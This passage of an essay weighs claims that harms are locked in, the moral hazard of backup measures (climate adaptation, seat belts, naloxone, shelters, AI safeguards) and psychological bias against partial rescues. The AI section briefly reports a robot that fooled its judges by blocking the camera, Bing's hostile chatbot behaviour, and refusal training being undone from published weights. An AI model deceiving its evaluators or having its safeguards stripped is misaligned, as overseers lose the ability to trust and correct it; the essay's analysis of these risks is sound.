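The problem is worse when the forecast is about what people will do. Suppose a hundred farmers could protect the valley by letting water into their fields. Twenty will do it whatever happens. The other eighty will do it only if they expect at least half of the farmers to join in, because otherwise they would lose their crops for nothing. If the local newspaper predicts that twenty will take part and everyone believes it, the prediction will come true, but so would a prediction of a hundred.

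Both predictions would come true, so the gloomy one coming true is no evidence that the flood was locked in. The editor could honestly say that she had reported what farmers were likely to do, but her report was one of the reasons they did it. Claims that the spread of AI is inevitable could likewise help to cause that spread.

The forecast's effect depends on how much each of the eighty bases their decision on what the others will do. If they had decided to keep their crops regardless, the newspaper would make no difference, and a cheerful forecast would only mislead the families downstream. Some forecasts also prevent the harm they predict, because a warning can shock people into acting. The example shows that a forecast can fulfil itself, but predicting that it will requires evidence about the people involved.

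Climate projections contain forecasts of this kind. *Current fossil fuel infrastructure does not yet commit us to 1.5 °C* compares stopping all emissions immediately with letting existing power stations, vehicles and factories run until they would normally retire. It calls an immediate stop extremely unlikely for social and economic reasons. That is surely right, and anyone planning a sea wall should take it into account. But a government deciding whether to close a power station can't treat its normal retirement date as fixed, just as the owner of the second reservoir couldn't treat his own refusal as fixed.

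Forecasters can reduce this danger by publishing what would happen under several courses of action, including ambitious ones, and by saying separately how likely they think each course is. The newspaper could report that twenty farmers have promised to help and that the rest would join if thirty more promised too.

### Tests for a claim of lock-in

Before moving effort away from prevention, people should put some questions to whoever says the harm is fixed.

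1. Which harm is locked in, and by what date? Evidence that homes will flood isn't evidence that people will drown.
2. What does the claim assume that people will do? If it assumes anything short of everything they could do, some of the harm may be avoidable.
3. Which remedies did the researchers consider? A loss that emission cuts can't prevent may still yield to better drains.
4. If acting and not acting seem to lead to the same result, how large a difference could the study have missed? The answer should be a number with a range around it.
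5. Does the result survive when someone removes any one country, model or data source? Have people using other methods found the same thing?
6. Could announcing the claim change what people do? If so, its later success proves less than it seems to.
7. If the claim is wrong, how soon will anyone find out, and what will they have lost by then?

The question about remedies is the hardest to answer, because nobody can list every remedy and people can always hope for one that doesn't exist yet. A reasonable standard is whether anyone can name an action, say who could take it, and give some reason to think it would work in time. A second crew with a pump two hours away would meet that standard, but a general belief that "science will find a way" would not.

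A claim of lock-in that fails a test may still be true, so failure should lower the estimated chance of lock-in, but not to zero. In the four-day example, even a crew certain it could save the wall should spend one day on the channel, because the first day there saves 20 homes and a fourth day on the wall would save only 12.

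## Whether preparing for damage weakens prevention

A channel above the valley limits the damage if the wall fails, but an owner who has one may look after the wall less carefully. This is the moral hazard objection to harm limitation. It is a prediction about behaviour, unlike objections about complicity or legitimation, so evidence can count for or against it. The size of any decline in care also matters, because a slightly neglected wall with a channel may still be safer than a well-kept wall without one.

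### How much neglect would cancel the benefit

Suppose that a catastrophe has probability *p* and would do *S* units of harm. Preparation cuts its severity by a fraction *r*, but people then take less care, which raises the probability by *d*. Expected harm is *pS* without preparation and (*p* + *d*)(1 − *r*)*S* with it. Preparation does net harm only if the second figure is larger:

(p + d)(1 − r) > p, so d > pr / (1 − r)

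If *p* is 30 percent and *r* is 20 percent, the break-even point is an increase of 0.3 × 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.075, or 7.5 percentage points. The preparation would do more harm than good only if it made people careless enough to raise the probability above 37.5 percent.

A measure that cuts severity by a fifth therefore breaks even if the probability rises by a quarter, and one that halves severity breaks even if the probability doubles. If *r* is greater than 1 − *p*, the break-even probability is above 100 percent, so even complete neglect of prevention could not cancel the benefit.

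In the valley, the chance of failure was 10 percent and the channel cut the damage from 1,000 homes to 400, so the break-even point is an increase of 15 percentage points. But *p* has to be what the probability would have been without the channel. Suppose the owner was about to make a repair that would have lowered the chance of failure to 4 percent, but cancelled it because he now had a channel. The break-even point is then 6 points, which is exactly how much he raised the probability by cancelling. The expected harm is 40 homes either way, so the channel only saved him the cost of the repair.

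In *Assessing Carbon Dioxide Removal Technologies Through Transitional Justice*, Fulvi and Mintz-Woo (2025) credit the philosopher David Morrow with the general point that proving a measure creates moral hazard isn't enough to condemn it, because its benefits may outweigh the prevention it discourages.

### When the people who relax are not the people who suffer

The formula adds up everyone's losses, so a measure can lower the total and still leave some people much worse off. Suppose the owner digs the channel and then neglects the wall until the chance of failure reaches 20 percent, which is below the break-even point of 25 percent.

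| | Expected loss, upper valley | Expected loss, lower valley | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No channel, 10% chance of failure | 40 homes | 60 homes | 100 homes |
| Channel, 20% chance of failure | 80 homes | 0 homes | 80 homes |

The total has fallen, but the channel can't protect the 400 homes in the upper valley, and their expected loss has doubled. For those families *r* is zero, so their break-even point is also zero, and any neglect makes them worse off. They would have a reasonable complaint despite the lower total.

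How far people relax their precautions probably also depends on who bears the loss. An owner who lives below his own dam has a reason to stop cutting corners at some point, but he has much less reason if he lives on a hill and nobody can sue him. Moral hazard is therefore likely to be greater where the person choosing the precautions is safe from the damage, so results from one kind of case may not apply to the other.

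### What people do when they learn about a backup plan

Most of the experiments come from climate research, where many people have worried that discussing adaptation or geoengineering would weaken support for cutting emissions. Carrico, Truelove and colleagues (2015), in *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?*, gave people a news article about an irrigation technology that, depending on the version, improved efficiency, reduced emissions or protected farms against drought. Political moderates who read the drought version rated climate change as a higher priority than moderates who read the other versions did, and were more willing to subsidise the technology. A second experiment did not reproduce this result. Neither experiment produced evidence that reading about adaptation lowered support for cutting emissions.

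These were measures of opinion, which people could express without giving up any money. Merk et al. (2016), in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, gave 658 Germans 10 euros each, which they could keep or spend on carbon offsets at 1 euro apiece. Everyone read about climate change. One group also read about cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, and another read a longer text about future warming, to check whether extra reading alone made a difference.

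People who had read only the basic text bought 4 offsets on average, those who had read the longer text bought 4.22, and those who had read about spraying bought 4.59. These differences were not statistically significant, but after adjusting for other factors, the researchers estimated that learning about spraying significantly increased purchases, by about 0.8 offsets.

The adjusted figure may be unreliable, because several of the factors were answers that people gave after reading the texts, such as how strongly they felt obliged to help, and the texts may have changed those answers too. The researchers had also excluded nearly half of those who finished the experiment, mostly for finishing too quickly. Even so, the unadjusted averages suggest that the true effect was between a fall of about 0.1 offsets and a rise of about 1.3, which is hard to reconcile with much moral hazard.

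Merk et al. think people who disliked the idea of spraying bought offsets to make it less likely. This explanation fits some of their results, but people who didn't object to laboratory research on spraying also bought more offsets.

A larger American experiment found no clear effect in either direction. In *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024) recruited 2,500 people for a study presented as being about current topics, and analysed the answers of the 2,284 who passed attention and comprehension checks. Everyone read about abortion and gene editing, and then, depending on their group, about racism, cutting emissions or reflecting sunlight. Participants could earn up to 30 pence and give it to a climate charity. About 15 percent of each group donated, and about 16 percent clicked on a climate petition. Support for a carbon tax was also similar across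 groups.

The researchers also tested whether they could rule out a meaningful effect, and concluded that learning about sunlight reflection changed the chance of donating by less than 5 percentage points. That is a loose limit when only 15 percent donate. Their best estimate was a rise of 0.6 points, with a margin of error of just over 3 points, so they could have missed a fall of 2 points, which would mean losing about one donor in seven.

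More recently, Byfuglien, Kvakkestad and Innocenti (2025), in *Mitigation and adaptation in agriculture*, surveyed 513 Norwegian vegetable and potato farmers. Some watched a 90-second video that presented cover crops, which protect the soil between harvests, as a way to cope with climate change. Others watched a video that presented them as a way to limit it, and the rest saw no video. The researchers asked the farmers about their support for a national agreement to cut farm emissions, and later checked official records to see who had applied for a cover crop subsidy.

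| | No video | Video on limiting climate change | Video on adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported the agreement | 54% | 66% | 75% |
| Applied for the subsidy | 15.4% | 16.8% | 15.6% |

Support was significantly higher after the adaptation video than after no video, but the two videos did not differ significantly. Some of the increase may therefore have come from watching any video about climate change. Only 369 farmers answered the question about support, and the adaptation video did not persuade those who had strongly opposed the agreement beforehand. It also did not change what farmers did. About half said they intended to apply for the subsidy, but only 16 percent applied.

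Some experiments have found moral hazard. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo cite one by Raimi and colleagues (2019), in which reading about geoengineering reduced Americans' support for emission cuts. The size of the reduction depended on how geoengineering was described. *Navigating Plan C*, published by SRM360, a website about reflecting sunlight, reports no such effect when people hear a neutral description that presents the technology as a complement to emission cuts and mentions its risks. A company selling the technology would have little reason to describe it that way.

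### From public opinion to government policy

These experiments measured what ordinary people said, bought or clicked on shortly after reading a text or watching a video, except for the farmers' subsidy applications, which came some months later. None measured policy, so they can't show whether a finance minister would cut the budget for clean energy because she expects a cheap rescue in 2060. Merk et al. say their result doesn't cover policymakers or interest groups.

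There is less evidence about policymakers, and some of it points the other way. Fulvi and Mintz-Woo describe a game by Andrews and colleagues (2022) in which some players acted as citizens and others as policymakers. The citizens showed little moral hazard, but the policymakers expected more and were reluctant to use geoengineering as a result. If real officials behave like this, fear of moral hazard could deprive people of protection even when moral hazard is absent. However, real officials may behave differently because, unlike the players, they face donors, elections and an oil industry.

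The scenarios that researchers prepare for governments are a more worrying sign. Many assume that people will remove large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air later this century. Carton and colleagues (2023), whom Fulvi and Mintz-Woo quote, call it "unequivocal" that this removal also substitutes for emission cuts in the scenarios, on a very large scale. This is partly a result of how the models work. If a model calculates the cheapest way to meet a temperature target, allowing more removal in 2070 will lead to smaller emission cuts in 2030. This doesn't show that any government has cut emissions less for this reason, but governments do use the scenarios to judge whether their plans are adequate. Anderson and Peters (2016) warned that if the removal then fails, society will be stuck with much higher temperatures.

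Fulvi and Mintz-Woo conclude that moral hazard is more of a theoretical concern than a demonstrated one. That seems fair for the general public, but it is too reassuring about governments, because hardly anyone has tested how they respond. In an informal SRM360 survey in November 2025, researchers and others in the field disagreed about whether reflecting sunlight would slow emission cuts or speed them up.

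### Seat belts

Road safety offers evidence from actual rules. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman studied the seat belts and other safety equipment that the US government began requiring in new cars in the 1960s. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20 percent higher without this equipment, so driving would have had to become 20 percent more dangerous to cancel the benefit.

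Peltzman concluded that almost the whole benefit had disappeared. He used the pattern of deaths before the rules to predict deaths afterwards, and the actual number was about as high as he predicted. His figures over time suggested that fewer people inside cars were dying, but that pedestrian deaths and non-fatal accidents had increased. If he was right, drivers had responded to the extra protection by driving faster or less carefully, which left them somewhat safer but put pedestrians in more danger.

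The conclusion depends on the prediction, and many other things about American roads changed in those years. Peltzman's comparisons between states also didn't show the same shift from occupants to pedestrians. Moral hazard wouldn't explain all of the missing benefit either, because some buyers would have chosen safer cars without any rule.

Later researchers had a better test because American states began requiring people to wear seat belts in different years, starting in the mid-1980s. Researchers could therefore compare states that had a law with states that didn't yet. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, found that wearing belts reduced total deaths, though by less than the federal road safety agency had assumed. They found no significant evidence that belts made people drive more carelessly.

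Some drivers do respond as Peltzman expected. Sobel and Nesbit (2007) found that professional racing drivers drove more recklessly as their cars became safer. But a racing driver wins prizes by taking risks and knows how well the car protects him. Someone driving to the supermarket gains little from taking a corner faster and probably doesn't think about the seat belt after fastening it.

### Naloxone

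The drug naloxone can reverse an opioid overdose within minutes. As overdose deaths rose in the United States, states passed laws that made naloxone easier to get, for example by letting pharmacists supply it without an individual prescription. Critics worried that people would take more dangerous doses if they expected someone to revive them.

Doleac and Mukherjee (2018), in *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations*, compared states before and after they passed these laws. They found more opioid-related emergency visits and thefts, no overall reduction in deaths, and a 14 percent rise in opioid-related deaths in the Midwest. Rees, Sabia and colleagues (2017) used a similar approach in *With a Little Help from My Friends* and found that the laws were associated with a 9 to 11 percent fall in opioid-related deaths and no increase in recreational use of prescription painkillers.

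The increase in emergency visits is weak evidence of moral hazard. People saved by naloxone can overdose again, so visits could rise because more people survive, even if nobody takes a bigger dose than before. Doleac and Mukherjee recognised this and presented their results as the combined effect of survival and riskier behaviour.

Deaths are a better measure, but they have a different problem. Fentanyl, an opioid much stronger than heroin, was spreading through the illegal drug supply in the same years and reached some regions before others. If it reached the Midwest at about the time the laws took effect, researchers could easily blame the laws for deaths that fentanyl caused. Doleac and Mukherjee thought that access to naloxone might have encouraged people to use fentanyl, but many users didn't know they were taking it.

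Passing a naloxone law also doesn't ensure that people have the drug. Abouk, Pacula and Powell (2019) separated the laws by type and found that deaths fell where pharmacists could supply naloxone on their own authority, but did not clearly fall under weaker laws. This makes it less likely that naloxone does net harm, since moral hazard should be greatest where the drug is easiest to get. It doesn't rule out some riskier opioid use, which could occur even if deaths fell greatly.

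### Shelters and the risk of war

Kahn's critics feared that a president who had read Kahn's table of postwar states and built enough shelters would be more willing to risk war. Shelters might also alarm an enemy, who could take a sudden evacuation as a sign that an attack was coming. But a leader who expects most of the population to survive might feel less pressure to strike first after an ambiguous radar signal.

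The historical record is little help here because nobody can test how a past crisis would have gone with better shelters. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy asked his civil defence chief whether people could leave the threatened American cities before an invasion of Cuba, and learned that little could be done in time. A critic of shelters can argue that good ones would have made the invasion more tempting, while a supporter can reply that a president who asks this question is looking for reasons to be careful.

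Comparing countries doesn't work well either. Governments tend to build shelters when they already expect trouble, as Kennedy did during the Berlin crisis of 1961, so shelters and danger would be correlated even if shelters had no effect on leaders' decisions. Switzerland has shelter space for its whole population, but it has no nuclear weapons and no plans to attack anyone.

Even a perfect comparison would need many wars to show whether shelters make war more likely. Suppose that the chance of nuclear war is 1 percent a year and that shelters would cut the deaths by 30 percent. They would do net harm if they raised the annual chance above about 1.43 percent. The probability of getting through 80 years without a nuclear war is about 45 percent at the lower rate and 32 percent at the higher one. Eighty years without one are therefore only weak evidence about which rate is correct, even though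 shelters reduce expected deaths only if the rate stays below the higher one.

The break-even figure also leaves out differences in who is protected. American shelters protect Americans, but a nuclear war would also kill people in Russia, China and many countries outside the conflict. For them, as for the families in the upper valley, *r* is zero, so any rise in the risk of war makes them worse off. The leader making the decision is probably better protected than anyone else.

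### Partial safeguards for AI

Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, make two arguments of this kind about AI. They support alignment work but think some of it could increase the danger.

One argument is that partial safeguards can create a false sense of security. A system may only appear safe. In one experiment, researchers trained a robot to grasp objects, and it learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, which fooled the people judging it. A safeguard may also work well on today's systems but fail on more capable ones. Governments may then see few accidents now and put off rules they will need later. Companies may also do safety work mainly for show.

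Their most striking example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved in obviously hostile ways after its release in 2023. They suggest that Microsoft's failure to train this behaviour away may have been good for the world, because many people learned about the problem and it did little harm. This conclusion is uncomfortable because it favours leaving faults in a product as a warning. It also applies only to faults that become noticeable before they become dangerous. Telling people plainly what a safeguard doesn't cover would give much of the same warning without exposing users to the fault.

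The other argument, which Guest and colleagues call the "dangerous valley" problem, holds even if no one is mistaken. Suppose a company would gain 10 units from releasing a system and lose 50 in a catastrophe, while society as a whole, including the company, would gain 40 and lose 1,000.

| Chance of catastrophe if released | Company's expected gain | Society's expected gain | Does the company release it? |
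|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 − 15 = −5 | 40 − 300 = −260 | No |
| 10% | 10 − 5 = 5 | 40 − 100 = −60 | Yes |
| 2% | 10 − 1 = 9 | 40 − 20 = 20 | Yes |

If safety work lowers the risk from 30 to 10 percent, the company releases a system it would otherwise have kept in the laboratory, and society ends up 60 units worse off. Lowering the risk further, to 2 percent, makes the release worthwhile for everyone. An unreleased system cannot cause a catastrophe through its release, so *p* in the break-even formula is zero and any increase is too much.

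The argument is weaker if the company would have released the system anyway, perhaps because a competitor was about to release its own. The safety work would then have cut the expected loss from 260 units to 60. The value of the safeguard depends on what the company would have done without it, just as the value of the channel depended on whether the owner would otherwise have repaired the wall.

Guest and colleagues support both claims with reasoning and examples, but nobody seems to have tested either in an experiment on people who decide whether to release AI systems. False security would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could give regulators or company managers the same evidence about a system's dangers, tell a random half about a partial safeguard, and see whether that half overestimated how much it helped. The dangerous valley would be harder to test, because people answering a questionnaire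 don't stand to gain or lose a fortune. The climate experiments can't substitute for these tests, since a person deciding how to spend 10 euros is in a very different position from a company whose profits depend on a release.

### Where the objection holds, and how to weaken it

The evidence for moral hazard is strongest where someone gains from taking a risk, knows about the protection and can leave the losses to others. In the 1980s, many American savings banks were close to failure, but the government insured their deposits, so savers had little reason to ask what the banks did with the money. Some owners made reckless loans, knowing that they would keep any profit and that the insurance fund would bear most of the loss. Taxpayers paid more than $100 billion. High interest rates and lax supervision also contributed, but the insurance made reckless lending much easier.

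The evidence is mostly against a large effect on ordinary drivers or on members of the public who learn about climate adaptation. The studies of naloxone conflict, and there is almost nothing to study for shelters. Governments that count on future carbon removal and companies that release AI systems look more like the savings banks than like drivers. It is reasonable to expect some moral hazard from them before anyone has measured it, and to design preparation with that in mind.

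Separate budgets would help where the channel might otherwise be funded with money meant for the wall. McLaren and colleagues similarly argued in 2019 that governments should set separate targets for cutting emissions and removing carbon dioxide, so that a promise to remove more couldn't excuse cutting less. But a council with separate budgets could still vote to cut the wall's budget the next year. Separate budgets can also be too rigid, because if the wall turns out to be past saving, its money should move to the channel quickly.

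Liability deals with the cause more directly, by making the person who relaxes pay for the damage. If the dam's owner had to pay for every flooded home, he would have a reason to maintain the wall even with a channel. He probably couldn't afford to replace 400 houses, though, and a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth. The law could require the owner to buy insurance, and the insurer would want to inspect the wall. For AI systems that could do more damage than any insurer would cover, there is a stronger case for the licences that Guest and colleagues suggest, which would let a regulator block a release. They also recommend outside audits, and keeping models on the developer's servers so that the developer can correct a mistaken release.

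Governments can also attach conditions to money for limiting harm. American towns must adopt rules about building on flood plains before their residents can buy federal flood insurance. A county could agree to pay for the channel only if the owner passed a yearly inspection of the wall. If he failed, closing the channel would punish the families below the dam, and the owner would know that no decent official would do it once water was coming through the wall. The county should therefore keep the channel open and penalize the owner, for instance with a fine large enough to pay for the repair.

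## How people judge partial rescues

After opening the channel and keeping 600 homes dry, some of the crew may still feel that they achieved very little, because 400 families have lost their houses. An official who expects to feel that way might not send a crew at all. The idea that partial rescue is futile gets much of its appeal from this feeling. Psychologists have studied its causes, and their results bear on whether it is evidence of what a rescue is worth.

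### The same lives in a larger disaster

Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, tested whether people value saving lives less when more lives are at risk. One extra candle is obvious in a room with one candle but hard to notice in a room with a hundred. The researchers suspected that people perceive deaths in much the same way, and called this "psychophysical numbing".

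In an earlier experiment they cite, the perceived size of a war's death toll grew roughly as the number of deaths to the power 0.32, even more slowly than a square root. If the value of saving lives followed that curve, cutting a death toll from 2,000 to 1,000 would seem about 18 times as valuable as cutting one from 99,000 to 98,000. But when people saw the same casualties as deaths per day instead of deaths per war, the exponent rose to 0.99, meaning that perceived size grew almost in proportion to the number of deaths.

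In the researchers' own first experiment, 54 students imagined being officials who were choosing between aid programmes. Two of the programmes would supply clean water to Rwandan refugees with cholera. Each would save 4,500 lives, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students rated each water programme only against a road programme and a jobs programme, on a scale from −6 to 6 where positive numbers favoured the refugees. The average rating was 0.45 for the small camp and −0.20 for the large one. When the researchers asked directly at the end where it was better to save lives, 44 percent of the students chose the smaller camp, 14 percent chose the larger one, and 42 percent had no preference.

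A second experiment, with 162 students, produced a bigger difference. A water-purifying plane would keep about 1,500 people alive each day in either a small or a large refugee camp. On a scale from 0 to 8, the students rated its benefit at 6.46 in small camps and 4.54 in large ones. They would have sent it to small camps 93 percent of the time and to large camps 59 percent of the time. The gap was about the same whether the large camp had hardly any clean water or already had 93 percent of what it needed. Favoring small camps could be sensible if aid works less well in large ones, where disease spreads more easily and people might riot over scarce water, but then the gap should have been widest when the large camp had the least water.

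Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, tried to repeat both experiments. FORRT's *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, reports that three attempts to repeat the first experiment found the opposite effect, and lists the overall outcome as mixed. The original experiment was small and its effect was modest, so these failures are strong evidence against it. The general finding has other support. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* cites studies by Bartels and by Jenni and Loewenstein in which people were less willing to help the same number of victims when more were in need. Still, it isn't safe to assume that people always undervalue rescues in large disasters.

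Better evidence suggests that these judgements depend on how the choice is presented. In a third experiment, Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked 165 students how many lives a treatment would have to save each year to deserve 10 million dollars. About 65 percent demanded more lives when the disease killed more people. Their median answer was 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year, and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. The 28 percent who gave the same number for every disease had a median answer of only 100. When the same students then saw how many lives each treatment would save and ranked the treatments side by side, only about 16 percent ranked them by the proportion of victims saved.

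*Pseudoinefficacy* (Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga, 2015) describes a study in which one group rated an airport safety measure that would save 150 lives, while others rated measures that would save 98, 95, 90 or 85 percent of 150 lives. Every percentage version had more support than the full 150, although 85 percent of 150 is only about 128. Most people can't tell whether 150 lives is a lot for a safety measure, but 85 percent sounds close to complete success.

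### When some people are beyond help

Västfjäll and colleagues wanted to know whether learning about people one can't help makes it less satisfying to help someone else. In their largest experiment, Americans looked at pictures of named children in need and rated the "warm glow" they would expect to feel if they donated. The instructions made clear which children a donation could reach. These are the averages for the 502 people who rated every combination:

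| Children helped | Children beyond help | Expected warm glow (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 53.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 49.6 |
| 1 | 6 | 45.4 |
| 2 | 0 | 53.7 |
| 2 | 1 | 51.4 |

People expected to feel about 8 points less pleasure from helping one child when six others were beyond help. They expected almost no extra pleasure from helping two children instead of one, so this pleasure, or "warm glow", does not measure how much good a donation does.

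In another experiment, the researchers replaced the six other children with unpleasant pictures unrelated to the child, such as a shark. These pictures also lowered the warm glow, while neutral shapes, tested in a separate experiment, did not. The experiment with unpleasant pictures had only 26 to 43 people per group and its result barely reached statistical significance, so it needs to be repeated with more people.

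Almost all these experiments measured what people expected to feel. In the exception, 94 Swedish students had 70 kronor each and could give some of it away. They gave 26.5 kronor on average to a single child, but 20.2 when the money would go to one of two children. They didn't know which of the two would get it, which may have discouraged some of them.

A person who feeds one child while six others fall ill has good reason to be sad and to feel less warm glow from helping. But it would be a mistake to conclude from the sadness that feeding the child was worth less.

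### How bad extinction seems

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a version of Parfit's comparison to members of the public. Participants considered no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked the outcomes in that order, as most did, then said which step was worse. Schubert and colleagues counted people as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they thought the step from 80 to 100 percent was the worse one. Different groups read different versions:

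| Version | UK sample | US sample |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder to consider the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants have a wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

Among people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, 86 percent found extinction uniquely bad even in the basic version, though only 28 people were in that group.

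The researchers concluded that people focus on the immediate deaths and neglect the long-term future. The answers to the zebra and sterility versions fit this conclusion, because those versions give people less reason to dwell on dying humans. But the majority's answer to the basic version isn't necessarily a mistake. The first step kills four times as many people as the second, so anyone who counts only deaths will think the first step is worse.

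People who read the reminder also learned that humanity could recover from losing 80 percent of its members, which some of them may have doubted, so the reminder did more than direct their attention to the future. In the wonderful-future version, they read that humanity would recover. People who changed their answers may have been responding sensibly to this new information, in which case the basic answer was reasonable given what they believed before.

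People's stated priorities also depend on the question they are asked. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that 63 percent of one American sample agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. Another American sample, asked to rank eight issues, on average ranked it below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Anyone citing the public's view of extinction therefore needs to say which question people were asked.

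### Gloomy messages

Coleman and colleagues found little sign that people rank extinction low because they think nobody can do anything about it. In one of their samples, 92 percent thought humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly. People had much less faith in individuals, however. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated governments' power to reduce the risk at 5.8 and typical citizens' power at 3.0.

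Bad news may discourage individual effort in particular. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues tested eleven ways of encouraging climate action on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a gloomy illustrated text about how climate change was happening faster and would do more damage than scientists had expected. A comparison group read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

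The gloomy text raised people's willingness to share a climate post on social media by 12.1 percent, more than any other message did. But its readers finished fewer pages of a slower, tedious task that planted real trees. Participants picked out certain numbers on a screen, and each page they finished planted one tree, up to a maximum of eight.

Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that the text may have made planting a few trees seem futile. They also suggest that people may have run out of patience, because the messages that reduced tree planting were the ones that took longest to get through. Some messages still had a negative effect after an adjustment for time, but the researchers added that analysis after seeing the results.

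The text also described how severe the damage would be, but did not claim that it was too late to prevent that damage. To test fatalism directly, researchers could give everyone the same forecast of total harm, tell a random half that part of it can no longer be prevented, and compare how hard each half works to reduce the rest. Another message in the experiment, the closest to an opposite, described successful campaigns and told people there was still "a window of opportunity". It raised support for climate policies but did not get people to plant more trees.

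If futility explains why people gave up, they were reasoning badly, because a tree absorbs as much carbon dioxide under a grim forecast as under a mild one. Eight trees may reasonably seem too few to bother with, but that was equally true before the bad news.

### What the bias undermines

These experiments suggest an argument against trusting the feeling that a partial rescue is hardly worth making:

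1. People tend to have this feeling when a rescue saves a small share of the victims, or when they have just thought about those whom nobody can save.
2. They would tend to have it in those cases whether or not the rescue was worthwhile.
3. A feeling that people are equally likely to have either way is not evidence either way.
4. So the feeling does not support the claim that partial rescue is futile.

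Suppose you think there is a 20 percent chance that a certain rescue is pointless, which is odds of 1 to 4. If people get the feeling about 80 percent of pointless rescues and 80 percent of worthwhile ones, having it should not change your mind:

1/4 × 0.8/0.8 = 1/4

If they get it for only 60 percent of worthwhile rescues, it is weak evidence that a rescue is pointless. The odds become 1/4 × 0.8/0.6 = 1/3, so the probability that the rescue is pointless rises from 20 to 25 percent.

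A defender of the feeling will object to step 2 because, if the share of victims saved affects what a rescue is worth, a feeling that responds to the share is working properly. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues assumed that in most circumstances "a life is a life", so their experiments measure how far people depart from that principle but can't prove it. According to The Psychologist, Slovic thinks people should value every life equally or at least recognise that large losses can threaten a whole society. The second standard would make rescues in large disasters more valuable, so it doesn't support the feeling either.

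The argument is safer if it relies on influences that nobody thinks are relevant. No moral theory implies that saving 85 percent of 150 people is better than saving all 150, or that a picture of a shark makes it less worthwhile to feed a child. The source of numbing may be equally irrelevant. According to an account published by the British Academy, people judge a death toll by comparing it with others they have come across. Most fatal events kill very few people, so people learn to tell small tolls apart but not large ones. On this account, a medium-sized disaster shocks people more in a country unused to mass deaths, though its victims lose no more than they would elsewhere.

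Even if the argument succeeds, it removes only one reason to believe that partial rescue is futile. It doesn't show that the belief is false or weaken arguments that don't rely on feeling discouraged by a large disaster. Bostrom's case for putting survival first, for example, depends on how many people could live in the future and how safe later centuries will be. Numbing also can't easily explain why people accept his case, because most people don't find extinction uniquely bad until someone mentions the future. The argument doesn't affect practical thresholds either, such as a sea wall that protects nobody until it is finished.

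### Explaining away the opposite intuition

The belief that each life counts equally also has psychological causes. Perhaps people hold it because adding is easy, or because schools and courts have taught them to treat everyone alike. In the disease experiment, few students ranked treatments by proportion once they could see how many lives each would save. Printing the number may make people count lives, just as printing a percentage makes them think about percentages. If dependence on presentation discredits the intuition that proportions matter, it seems to discredit the intuition that each life counts equally too.

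Judging by percentages led people to prefer a measure that would save fewer of the same 150 lives. This discredits judging by percentages more than it discredits counting each life equally, which gives the same answer however the researcher words the question. But consistency isn't enough to justify a rule, because a rule that ignored everyone over 60 would be consistent too.

The stronger defence is that equal counting rests on the thought that a refugee loses as much by dying in a camp of 250,000 as in a camp of 11,000, as well as on a feeling about totals. A sceptic can rightly reply that this thought is another intuition with a cause of its own. But every intuition has a cause, and anyone who rejected them all for that reason would have no moral views left. What the intuition responds to matters more. Concern for the refugee responds to what will happen to her, which nearly everyone agrees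 is relevant, while the number of strangers in her camp is relevant only if someone can explain why.

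## What AI systems already in use have made irreversible

Copies of published AI models will stay in circulation whatever anyone decides now. Skills that only the leading companies' models have today will probably spread, though that depends on what other developers choose to publish. Companies and governments can still decide whether more powerful systems get built. People who call AI unstoppable tend to assume that because some of these developments can't be reversed, none of the others can be prevented.

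### Copies of published models

A company that runs a model on its own servers can correct it for every user at once or switch it off, but it can do neither once it publishes the weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that hosting sites can delete a model, which stops many casual users, but that a determined person can still get it from someone who kept a copy. The developer can publish a safer version but can't make anyone switch to it.

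Developers train models to refuse harmful requests by adjusting the models' weights, so once the weights are published, people who have them can undo that training. Most users lack the skill or the wish to do so. Developers are trying to make models harder to alter, but it is uncertain how well their methods work against determined attackers.

The copies will therefore continue to exist, but much of the harm that people could do with them is still avoidable. Governments can influence who uses them, for example. In July 2026, less than a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its open model Kimi K3, the White House suggested that it might ban American companies from using Chinese models. According to *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, an article on the Japanese technology site @IT, 235 companies soon signed a letter against restricting open models. A ban would probably change what law-abiding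 companies do, but it wouldn't delete the copies, and criminals would have little reason to obey it.

Bengio and colleagues call the danger that a new release adds to what already exists its "marginal risk", and warn that small additions can build up. If each release raises the total risk by 2 percent, no single release seems important, but after twenty of them the risk is 1.02²⁰ ≈ 1.49 times what it was. A developer might defend another release by saying that models almost as dangerous are already available. Nobody can take back those models, but the developer is still responsible for the risk that the new one adds.

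### Abusive images

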